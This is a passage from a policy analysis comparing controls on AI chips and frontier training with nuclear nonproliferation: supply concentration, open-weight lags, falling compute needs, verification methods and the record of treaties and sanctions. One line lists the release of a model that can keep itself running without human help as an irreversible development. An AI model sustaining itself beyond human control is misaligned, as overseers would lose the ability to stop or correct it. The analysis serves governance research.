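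States without frontier developers do not necessarily oppose binding rules. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on talks about autonomous weapons, and many of them want a treaty. Such a treaty would restrict what armies do with AI but still let countries build their own civilian models, so it would restrict latecomers much less than a cap on training would.

The benefits that researchers propose to share also differ somewhat from what these governments have requested. Emery-Xu and colleagues would offer them the use of models over a network. That could bring most of the economic gains, and it is probably the only offer compatible with keeping the technology in a few hands. But the 2024 resolution on capacity-building is about helping countries develop AI themselves, which requires chips, data centres and trained engineers. Belfield would offer certified countries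 the chips. Scher and colleagues would also let parties buy chips, with purchases normally approved, but only to run existing models and to train new ones below the cap.

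## Whether chips can be controlled as fissile material is

Training a frontier model requires a large number of AI chips, just as building a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Supporters of controls on training therefore want governments to account for chips much as they account for fissile material. How well that would work depends on seven properties of the two inputs.

| Property | Enriched uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
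|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | At least six makers of each dual-use item that a plant needs | One company makes about 90% of the most advanced chips |
| Making it oneself | Difficult, but more than a dozen states have enriched uranium | More difficult; no country makes the best chips without foreign equipment |
| Detection | Radioactive, but a bomb needs only a small volume | Not radioactive, but frontier training needs a large data centre |
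| Effect of use | Reactors and bombs consume it | Chips last for years and can train many models |
| Civilian demand | Mostly reactor fuel, at low enrichment | Most industries |
| Copying the product | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy the model |
| Dangerous amount | Roughly constant | Falls every year |

Advanced chips come from fewer suppliers than fissile material does. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, puts the share made by TSMC of Taiwan at 90%. TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

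Chips are also harder to make than fissile material. Pakistan built centrifuges from stolen designs and imported parts, whereas new chipmaking processes have usually taken decades to mature, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). But countries have a stronger commercial motive to make chips, because the civilian market for good ones is huge. Horowitz and Kahn expect that Chinese companies could eventually copy the technology, and Chinese factories already meet part of the country's demand.

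Neither chips nor fissile material is clearly easier to detect. Inspectors can identify uranium and plutonium by their radiation, but no detector at a port can identify a chip. The highly enriched uranium for one device, however, has a volume of only about a litre and a half. To perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, in a data centre that draws tens of megawatts. A government could hide the uranium more easily than the data centre, though a few hundred smuggled chips would fit in an ordinary office building.

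A reactor uses up its fuel, so a supplier can eventually stop it by halting deliveries. Chips can be reused, so a developer who already has them can start another training run without new deliveries. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry and colleagues accept that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. If so, selling chips is closer to selling an enrichment plant than to selling fuel. Nuclear suppliers routinely sell fuel but have almost never sold enrichment plants to newcomers.

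Civilian demand makes chips much more costly to control than fissile material. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and most reactors run on uranium that can't be used in a weapon without further enrichment, so governments can refuse highly enriched uranium to almost everyone at little economic cost. The chips that train frontier models also run ordinary models for businesses and consumers, so limiting chip sales hurts many buyers who don't plan to train models.

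### What a copy of the weights saves

Stolen model weights are much more useful than a bomb design stolen by a country with no uranium or plutonium, because the thief no longer needs the chips that trained the model. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, and estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

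Developers also make copies during ordinary training, when they spread the weights over many machines and save intermediate versions. These copies make it harder to confirm that a company has deleted a model, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem.

Some developers publish their weights, and the delay before they match the best closed models is short. The latest measurement, from 16 October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.) On tests of cyber ability, the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months on its own cyber tests, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models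 on Cyber?*

The lag in general ability looks slightly shorter. In May 2026 Epoch AI put it at four months on average since January, up from the three months it had found earlier. But open models may do better on public tests than elsewhere. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. An average of four months could then be seven or eight.

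The newest open models can also be much weaker than frontier models at particular skills. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 "significantly below" the most recent frontier models at cyberattack.

These figures suggest that a country that cannot buy enough chips to train its own frontier model would wait roughly half a year to download an equivalent. It would still need many chips to serve a large population, so chip controls would still limit how widely it could use the model. The delay depends on someone else training and publishing such models. A worldwide cap on training would bind developers of open models too, so it would stop new releases above the cap.

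### How much compute a capability needs

The amount of fissile material in a bomb has changed little since 1945. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the IAEA still assumes 8 kg for a first device. Better designs can use somewhat less, but below a certain minimum a chain reaction will not sustain itself. Inspectors will therefore be able to rely on much the same figure in 20 years.

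Researchers know of no such minimum for AI. Better algorithms and better training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If that compute falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will come under a cap of 10²⁴ after *t* years, where

t = ln(10²⁶ / 10²⁴) / ln g = ln 100 / ln g

At a threefold yearly gain this takes 4.2 years, at sixfold 2.6 and at sixteenfold 1.7.

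The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others, who used data from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study. Both figures predate the models of the last two years, and most newer estimates are higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

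C = k ln F + b

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year and *k* averaged 0.168, so the compute needed fell by a factor of exp(1.77), or about six, each year.

That result depends heavily on *k*, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of models, all from Meta. The estimated yearly gain is fourfold for the Llama 2 family and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. The compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in 3.3 years at the fourfold rate, or 1.5 years at the twentyfold rate.

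MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute so far. The compute needed falls sixteenfold a year by the median of these lines and sixtyfold by a weighted average. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho warns that such lines are based on only a few models and have sometimes produced absurd results, including a 30,000-fold yearly gain. His own best guess is a tenfold yearly gain.

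| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | 3× | – | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | – | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | – | 1.1 |

The ranges are very wide. The fall would take 6.6 years at 2× and just over one year at 50×, and at 1× it would never happen. Developers may also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

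A single yearly rate also may not hold under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones: the switch to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If most gains work this way, a cap that stopped runs from growing would also slow the fall in compute needs. But the experiments behind this finding used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates them to 10²³. Ho also points out that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data matters too.

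Some of the better data comes from existing models, through distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. So each powerful model that a company publishes, or fails to protect, can reduce the compute others need to train the next one.

A government that wanted to keep a capability out of reach would have to keep lowering its training cap. In the 1990s Washington raised its supercomputer limits because ordinary computers kept overtaking them. A training cap would run into the same problem as it fell to the level of equipment that many people own. Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unregistered, and 16 H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in 18 days. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of six each year, one that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would come within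 reach of such a group in about five years. With a factor of three it would take more than eight years, and with a factor of sixteen just over three.

Falling compute needs do less to weaken a control meant only to keep a rival behind. The leading country's companies also benefit from the discoveries that reduce those needs, and they have more chips to use them on. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a rival that reaches today's frontier in three years will probably find that the frontier has moved. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute may delay others' access to a capability without preventing it. A delay may be enough for an export control, but under a treaty against a catastrophic capability, governments would need to use the time to prepare for that capability.

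### What inspectors could check

The IAEA can weigh and sample nuclear material, but nobody can yet reliably establish what an AI model will do by examining its inner workings. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers computing power one of the most promising things to verify instead. Advanced monitoring on the chips themselves is still a few years away, so the board expects a gradual approach to begin with other methods, such as developers' reports and cryptographic records that are hard to falsify. It judges that outsiders could verify, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training. They could also check where the training data came from and whether the developer followed its declared safety procedures.

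In the simplest scheme, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the data-centre operator would check for that notice before providing the chips. This needs no new technology and would work well for companies that rent computing power, but not for a government that trained a model secretly in its own data centre.

Rival governments would want evidence that does not depend on trusting the operator. The board describes four possibilities:

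| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips | The result of an agreed test, without revealing the model or the test data | Probably not secure against every government |
| Tamper-detecting meters fitted to existing equipment | Power use and traffic between chips | Cannot show what the chips are calculating |
| Monitors built into future chips | Potentially any property of the calculation | A few years to develop and install widely |
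| Data centres that rivals build and guard together | That sensitive work takes place under agreed conditions | Does not cover work done elsewhere |

Experts disagree about whether monitoring through hardware could satisfy rival governments. The board collected estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale to "total impossibility". In August 2026 Barnett wrote that such mechanisms still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before they could withstand attack by a state. If governments did not trust these mechanisms, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, which would also end the chips' civilian use.

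Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms-control inspections in 2023, is more hopeful. According to the summary of his argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), governments could make AI no harder to verify than some nuclear agreements were, provided that they concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Barnett cites the START treaties as a political precedent, since Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections under them despite deep mistrust. But START inspectors were mainly counting missiles and warheads, whereas chip inspectors would also have to find out what the chips are doing, which the owner can change within minutes.

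Inspection gets harder as training needs less compute, because inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which separate clusters work together over a network. A cheat could use this method to combine many groups of chips, each small enough to escape registration. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, but admits that a competent cheat might evade the providers.

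### The argument over the nuclear comparison

Horowitz and Kahn think these difficulties come from using the wrong model. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an input that others can get only from them. In their view, AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them to China on a large scale, the suppliers' lead is temporary, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. They would rather copy bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that nearly every country uses.

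Their objection is weaker on the nuclear side than on the AI side. They call the nuclear inputs finite and geographically concentrated raw materials, but enriched uranium and plutonium are manufactured, and many countries have uranium ore. The plants that make these materials are the scarce input, and smugglers supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Smuggling alone therefore does not show that chips are harder to control. Copied model weights and falling compute needs are much better evidence for their conclusion, because neither has a nuclear equivalent.

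Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a single old bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves. This difference is a good reason not to expect a chip control to work like a ban on bombs, but it also makes leaks more tolerable. A nuclear control has failed if enough plutonium for one bomb gets through, whereas a chip control that lets through a tenth of the chips a country wants still keeps the rest from its developers. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage all at once, in which case a single leak could matter as much as a bomb. They regard that prospect as unproven, but the case for a strict cap largely depends on it.

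Sastry and colleagues concede most of the differences between chips and fissile material, including that released weights have no parallel in nuclear proliferation. They claim only that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models, all of which people can copy. Horowitz and Kahn's criticism does not refute this, since a regulator who gives up on chips has no better input to control. But controlling chips may still not be enough.

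Hatz also defends the comparison. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many do not propose copying a nuclear institution. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, some study failures such as the Baruch Plan, and some use the ambitious proposals of the 1940s to argue that governments can consider radical ones now. For these purposes, a difference between the technologies can itself be the lesson. One of the works, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that important AI ideas would leak even under wartime secrecy. This suggests that it would be hard to keep more efficient training methods from spreading.

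Hatz answers the charge that the comparison is useless, but not Horowitz and Kahn's main objection, which is to building a regime on it. Hatz reports that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" also stress how badly the original would fit.

### Whether governments are losing the chance to act

Nuclear rules developed over decades, often in response to a crisis such as India's 1974 nuclear test. Barnett argues that governments cannot count on having that long with AI. He lists 15 developments that could stop them from restraining training later, even if they all agreed to, and rates how reversible each one is.

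He considers five developments almost impossible to reverse: more efficient algorithms, entirely new methods of training or running models, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can keep itself running without human help. All five involve knowledge or software that people can copy. He considers the spread of untracked chips difficult but not impossible to reverse, because inspectors could find and collect them.

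Barnett recommends that governments begin tracking chips, fit new ones with tamper-resistant location reporting, pay for research on monitoring and require companies to report what their models can do. None of these measures would stop development. Nobody knows in advance where the point of no return lies, so he thinks governments should act before they have clear evidence that they are approaching it.

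His argument is persuasive about direction but much less so about timing. The estimates he cites for the yearly fall in compute needs range from threefold to sixtyfold. In the example above, the lowest estimate gives four years and the highest gives one. The case for acting early also depends on how likely governments are ever to want a halt. Even a government that thinks this unlikely has some reason to track chips, because tracking would help enforce existing export controls.

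Barnett describes the burden of his measures as relatively small, but it would fall more heavily on some countries than others. He would restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent computing power from large data centres instead. He would also allow chipmaking equipment only into countries that seem likely to comply with a future agreement. Companies that already run the largest data centres would lose little and might gain customers. A country that hoped to build its own industry would have to give up part of that plan before any treaty exists.

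## Why states resist unequal rules, and whether the rules work

Governments have used dates, criteria, lists and private agreements to decide which states may have a technology, and excluded states have reacted in very different ways.

| Case | Kind of line | Compensation | Exceptions | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Cutoff date | Civilian cooperation; a promise to negotiate disarmament | None in the text | Nearly all states joined; three never signed and one announced its withdrawal | Nine nuclear-armed states |
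| Enrichment sales, rules of 2011 | Criteria | Fuel from the market and from reserves | Argentina and Brazil, on the Additional Protocol | Members held up the text for years | No known open sale to a newcomer |
| Nuclear trade with India | Treaty membership and full safeguards | None before 2008 | The waiver of 2008 | India built its own reactors and bombs | Slower nuclear power, but a growing arsenal |
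| Iran, agreement of 2015 | Limits on one country | Relief from sanctions | None | Iran complied until a year after the United States left | Limits held until 2019 |
| American nuclear partners | Country-by-country agreements | Reactors and fuel | Japan may reprocess; Saudi Arabia may get a plant | The Emirates accepted, South Korea kept asking, Saudi Arabia held out | None of these last three enriches |
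| Supercomputers | Supplier agreement, then tiers | Machines under supervision | Some countries moved up a tier | India built PARAM; Russia evaded the rules | Some delay, until ordinary computers overtook the limits |
| AI chips since 2022 | Named countries and company ownership | Rental from American companies | American-owned buyers; some sales to China | Chinese companies rented abroad and bought through subsidiaries; South-East Asia mostly complied | Scarce chips in China, with an uncertain effect on its models |
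| Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | Nationality | None | Approved American organisations | Allies lost confidence; a customer sued | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| China's draft rules on AI models | Size, compute or ranking of the model | Use through servers in China | Weights already public | Developers have reason to publish early | Still a draft in early December 2026 |
| Proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | One limit for all new training | Monitored chips | Models that already exist | None yet | Not in force |

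The NPT is more openly unequal than the Diffusion Rule of 2025 but met less resistance. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a weapon before a fixed date, so no other state can ever qualify, yet nearly every state joined. The Diffusion Rule let governments and companies earn better terms, but the European Commission protested at once and the US government dropped the rule within four months. Much of the difference arose because most NPT members did not want a bomb, while nearly every country in the Diffusion Rule's middle group wanted chips. Governments also object to how rule-makers treat them, and those objections need different remedies from objections to being denied access.

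### What excluded states object to

India objects that the NPT's five recognised powers did nothing to earn their status except test nuclear weapons early. A standard that those powers also had to meet, and could fail, would answer this complaint. Admitting India as a sixth power would leave the next country with the same complaint. The suppliers' 2011 criteria for selling enrichment plants fall short of such a standard because they exempt the nuclear-weapon states, including China, which would not meet them. States are unlikely to accept a standard that could make them give up nuclear weapons they already have, but they might accept one for AI chips, where a licence can have conditions and an end date.

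Brazilian software companies complain that the November 2026 chip rule helps their American competitors. The rule does favour American-owned buyers, whatever officials intended. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) found that a supplier's strategic position explains its most sensitive nuclear transfers and that economic motives do not. That finding may not apply to the chip rule, because he studied why states help others, not why they restrict sales. Washington could answer the complaint by offering the exemption to any operator that accepts equivalent reporting and lets American investigators in. It would then struggle to give a security reason for refusing a Brazilian company that agreed to those terms.

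Non-nuclear-weapon states say that the nuclear-weapon states have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. To be satisfied, they would need scheduled reductions, inspectors to confirm them, and some penalty for falling behind, rather than another promise to negotiate. The parties could have let the treaty lapse as a penalty until 1995, when they gave up that power.

South Africa objected when suppliers wanted to make the Additional Protocol a condition for buying enrichment technology. It had joined the NPT in 1991, six years before the IAEA adopted the protocol. Suppliers are free to refuse a sale, but when they all set the same condition, a buyer has to accept it or go without. Suppliers could offer something new in return for each new condition, or ask all the treaty's parties to approve it. Freezing the original terms would be a mistake, though, because rules that nobody can tighten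 when gaps are discovered will not work for long. The IAEA wrote the protocol because ordinary inspections had missed Iraq's secret programme.

Pakistan complains that suppliers exempted India because Washington wanted India as a friend. There is good evidence that suppliers generally behave this way. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann compiled data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries use nuclear help to strengthen their allies and to win over the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies also favour other democracies.

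Suppliers could answer Pakistan by publishing a standard before they consider any applicant, as Rafael Grossi proposed in 2016. The standard might include an applicant's record of spreading nuclear technology, which would favour India. But suppliers would then have to explain why China, a member of the group, has a vote when, according to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), it gave Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium in the 1980s.

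### How they resist

Protest is the easiest form of resistance, and a government can protest rules while complying with them. Many of the states that condemn the nuclear powers at review conferences also allow IAEA inspectors into their own nuclear plants.

To delay a rule, a state needs a vote on it. Turkey and South Africa used their votes to hold up the 2011 enrichment rules, and both got changes to the text. Pakistan has used the same kind of veto against negotiations on a fissile-material treaty.

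Self-reliance is slow and expensive, but it permanently reduces the supplier's leverage. India finished its reactors without Canada and built a supercomputer without Cray. Switching to another supplier is quicker if one exists. Pakistan got its power reactors from China, while a country that cannot get American chips depends on how many chips Huawei can spare.

Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. A state that leaves loses its claim to nuclear trade and gives its neighbours reason to fear that it is seeking nuclear weapons. Violations by states that remain in the treaty may do more damage than withdrawals. Kaplow (2014) argues that when each member's restraint depends on the restraint of the others, past compliance with a regime affects later compliance, and he finds strong support for this in data on nuclear violations.

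Governments may have a reason to keep some violations quiet. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) argues that publicity can weaken international rules by revealing how often states break them, so enforcers choose which cases to expose. Doing so may protect the regime, but a state they expose can fairly complain that they kept other states' violations quiet.

A country subject to the American chip rules can neither veto them nor withdraw from them, because the United States writes them alone. If its protests fail, it can build its own chips or find another seller, and either weakens the controls. A treaty takes longer to write and is easier to obstruct, but it gives an unhappy government options other than working around it.

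### Why effects are hard to measure

Suppose 190 governments are deciding whether to join a treaty against nuclear weapons, and ten of them want a bomb. The other 180 join. The ten stay out, and five of them build a bomb. No member has a bomb and half of the non-members do, even though the treaty changed no government's behavior.

A treaty's effect is hard to measure because of the selection problem. Researchers need to know what members would have done without the treaty, and members may never have wanted nuclear weapons. The same problem can distort estimates of other measures. Governments impose sanctions mainly on states that the threat of sanctions failed to deter, so sanctions look less effective than they are. Nuclear suppliers may choose to help states that are already determined to build a bomb, which would make their help look more decisive than it was.

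### Does nuclear assistance spread weapons?

Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* makes the main statistical case for restricting supply, covering 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Kroenig excludes ordinary reactors and counts assistance as "sensitive" only if a supplier helped design a bomb, provided a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material.

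He uses a Cox proportional-hazards model, which starts from a baseline risk *h₀(t)* of acquiring nuclear weapons at time *t* and multiplies it according to a country's characteristics:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here *x₁* is 1 if the country has received sensitive assistance and 0 otherwise. Kroenig estimates its coefficient *β₁* at 2.093, and exp(2.093) is about 8.1, so a country that had received such assistance ran about eight times the risk of an otherwise similar country, an increase of 711%. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%. Industry mattered even more, as countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity ran about 31 times the risk of those that did not.

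To deal with selection, Kroenig also compared recipients with non-recipients that resembled them in wealth, rivalries, alliances and other respects. The estimated effect grew to more than 1,200%. But he could match countries only on what he could measure, which did not include a government's private determination to get a bomb.

Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and the model has nine explanatory variables, so small changes could alter the result substantially. Kroenig's finding held when he left out China, Israel and Pakistan in turn, the three of the nine that had received sensitive help. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler, in the replication data for *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, report that using a broader measure of national capability overturns it. Only four of the 12 recipients on Kroenig's list have nuclear weapons, including North Korea,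 which tested after his data end. The other eight include Japan, Brazil, Taiwan and Egypt.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, goes further than Kroenig and finds that even training scientists or supplying research and power reactors makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. His dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, explains that civilian cooperation creates a nuclear bureaucracy and expertise, which make governments more willing to start a weapons programme.

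Nicholas Miller of Dartmouth College disputes the link between power stations and weapons programmes. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), he counts 28 countries that had power reactors in operation or under construction and never pursued a bomb between 1945 and 2009. Another 17 pursued one after 1954, but only five of them had started an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running. Comparing countries year by year, Miller finds that those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to start a weapons programme.

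Miller suggests two reasons. Power reactors attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, so a weapons programme alongside them is easier to detect. They also make a country vulnerable to sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counts help such as the Canadian research reactor behind India's first nuclear explosion, while Miller looks only at reactors built to generate electricity.

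Scott Kemp, a specialist in nuclear technology, doubts that suppliers can withhold enrichment technology. He studied the history of centrifuge programmes and argued that a country with fairly modest skills could build centrifuges without foreign help. According to Miller's summary of his evidence, most countries that did so escaped detection. If Kemp is right, the trigger list and the denial notifications mainly stop states that would rather buy than build. But Iraq tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991, including centrifuges, and spent billions of dollars without getting a bomb. Pakistan, Iran and Libya all used stolen or smuggled designs, so they evidently thought outside help was worth having. A success rate is also hard to work out from past programmes, because a secret programme that failed may never have been discovered.

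### Do threats and treaties restrain states?

American sanctions have a poor record against weapons programmes that are already under way. Miller counts three successes in 22 cases, according to *Roundtable XI-9*, a discussion of his book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019).

Miller (2014) thinks this count misses most of the effect. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* combines statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a record of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the 1970s Congress passed laws that required penalties, which made the threat believable. After that, states that depended heavily on the United States for trade or protection were deterred from starting weapons programmes, and only isolated governments still tried. South Korea and Taiwan fit the argument because they had started before the laws existed and gave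 way under American pressure.

The main difficulty is that Miller's turning point of 1976 comes just after two other changes that could have had the same result. The NPT took effect in 1970, and the suppliers began meeting in 1975. Miller's finding held when he controlled for whether each state had ratified the treaty. But Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, points out that the treaty may also have influenced states simply by existing, for instance by making sanctions easier to justify. A statistical test could hardly separate a change in 1970 from one in 1976.

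Miller argues in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Center for a New American Security, 2019) that sanctions deter only if a government believes it can avoid them by not pursuing nuclear weapons. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 war but stayed under sanctions. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later a US-backed NATO air campaign helped to overthrow its government. The United States later left the nuclear agreement with Iran while Iran was complying. These cases give governments reason to doubt American promises of sanctions relief.

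Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed the selection problem for the NPT itself in 2016. They used each state's record with other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make treaty commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, although a government's treaty record may not reveal what it privately wants. Researchers also have few non-members left to compare with members.

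### Whether the powerful cooperate

Andrew Coe, another reviewer, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the superpowers colluded to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In their account, if the United States had let its friends have the bomb, the Soviet Union would have done the same for its own. Neither would have gained much advantage over the other, and both would have lost influence over the new nuclear states, so each did better by helping to deny the bomb to everyone else. Coe reports that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed nuclear weapons even for countries that were suspected candidates but never pursued them. Miller puts more weight on China's 1964 test, which made American officials fear that other countries would follow. Coe and Vaynman explain why the superpowers would cooperate, but it is harder to tell how many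 bombs that cooperation prevented.

Eliza Gheorghe, in her history of the nuclear market, also treats cooperation among the great powers as decisive. She argues that when suppliers compete, a buyer can play them off against one another until one relaxes its terms, and that great powers are worse at preventing this when they are rivals. Kroenig casts doubt on the commercial part of her argument with his finding that states are more likely to provide sensitive nuclear help when they share an enemy with the recipient. That fits China's aid to Pakistan better than a search for sales does. On either account, restraint is harder to maintain when the great powers are hostile to each other.

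### Restricted supply or lack of demand

Kroenig concludes that the best predictor of whether a state gets nuclear weapons is its ability to do so, whether through foreign help or its own industry. Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, thinks nuclear weapons are rare mainly because most governments decided against them.

Forecasters who considered only whether countries could build nuclear weapons overestimated how many would. Robichaud cites a review of forecasts made between 1949 and 1964, most of which treated the spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to make a bomb had yet resisted the temptation. After India's 1974 nuclear explosion, the CIA named ten countries that might follow. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since.

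Many more countries industrialised over the same decades. If lack of ability had been the main obstacle, weapons programmes should have become more common, but Miller finds that states started fewer of them after the late 1970s. Lack of demand therefore explains more of the limited spread of nuclear weapons than restricted supply does. Demand was low partly because of policy, since alliances made a bomb less necessary and the threat of sanctions raised the economic cost of seeking one. Restricting supply mattered most for the few governments that still wanted a bomb, because it slowed them down and gave others time to apply pressure.

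Nearly every government wants AI for its economy, so it matters whether nuclear weapons stayed rare because supply was restricted or because few states wanted them. If restricted supply was the main reason, the few companies and countries that control chipmaking could keep frontier training rare too, despite strong demand, until a supplier stopped cooperating or an excluded country learned to make good enough chips. If low demand was the main reason, the nuclear record is much less encouraging, because few governments will decide they can do without AI. Controls would have to hold against most of the world rather than a handful of determined states. Friendly governments as well as hostile ones would look for ways around them, and rival suppliers would have plenty of customers. The physical differences between chips and uranium would also make evasion harder to stop.

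The chip controls have had some of the effects each explanation predicts. Chips are scarce in China, as expected when supply is restricted, but Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad and the Chinese government is funding a domestic chip industry.

A government can want AI without wanting to train a frontier model. Most countries with nuclear power stations buy fuel instead of enriching uranium. A government that could rely on foreign models and rented chips might likewise see little point in paying for its own frontier developer. But the suspension of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 gave governments a reason not to rely on foreign models.

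Miller's argument about sanctions also suggests that a supplier may have more influence if it keeps selling. A country that runs its economy on imported chips has much more to lose by breaking the seller's conditions than one that cannot buy them. That influence depends on rewarding countries that cooperate, but Singapore and Malaysia had both acted against chip diversion before Washington put them on its list in November 2026.
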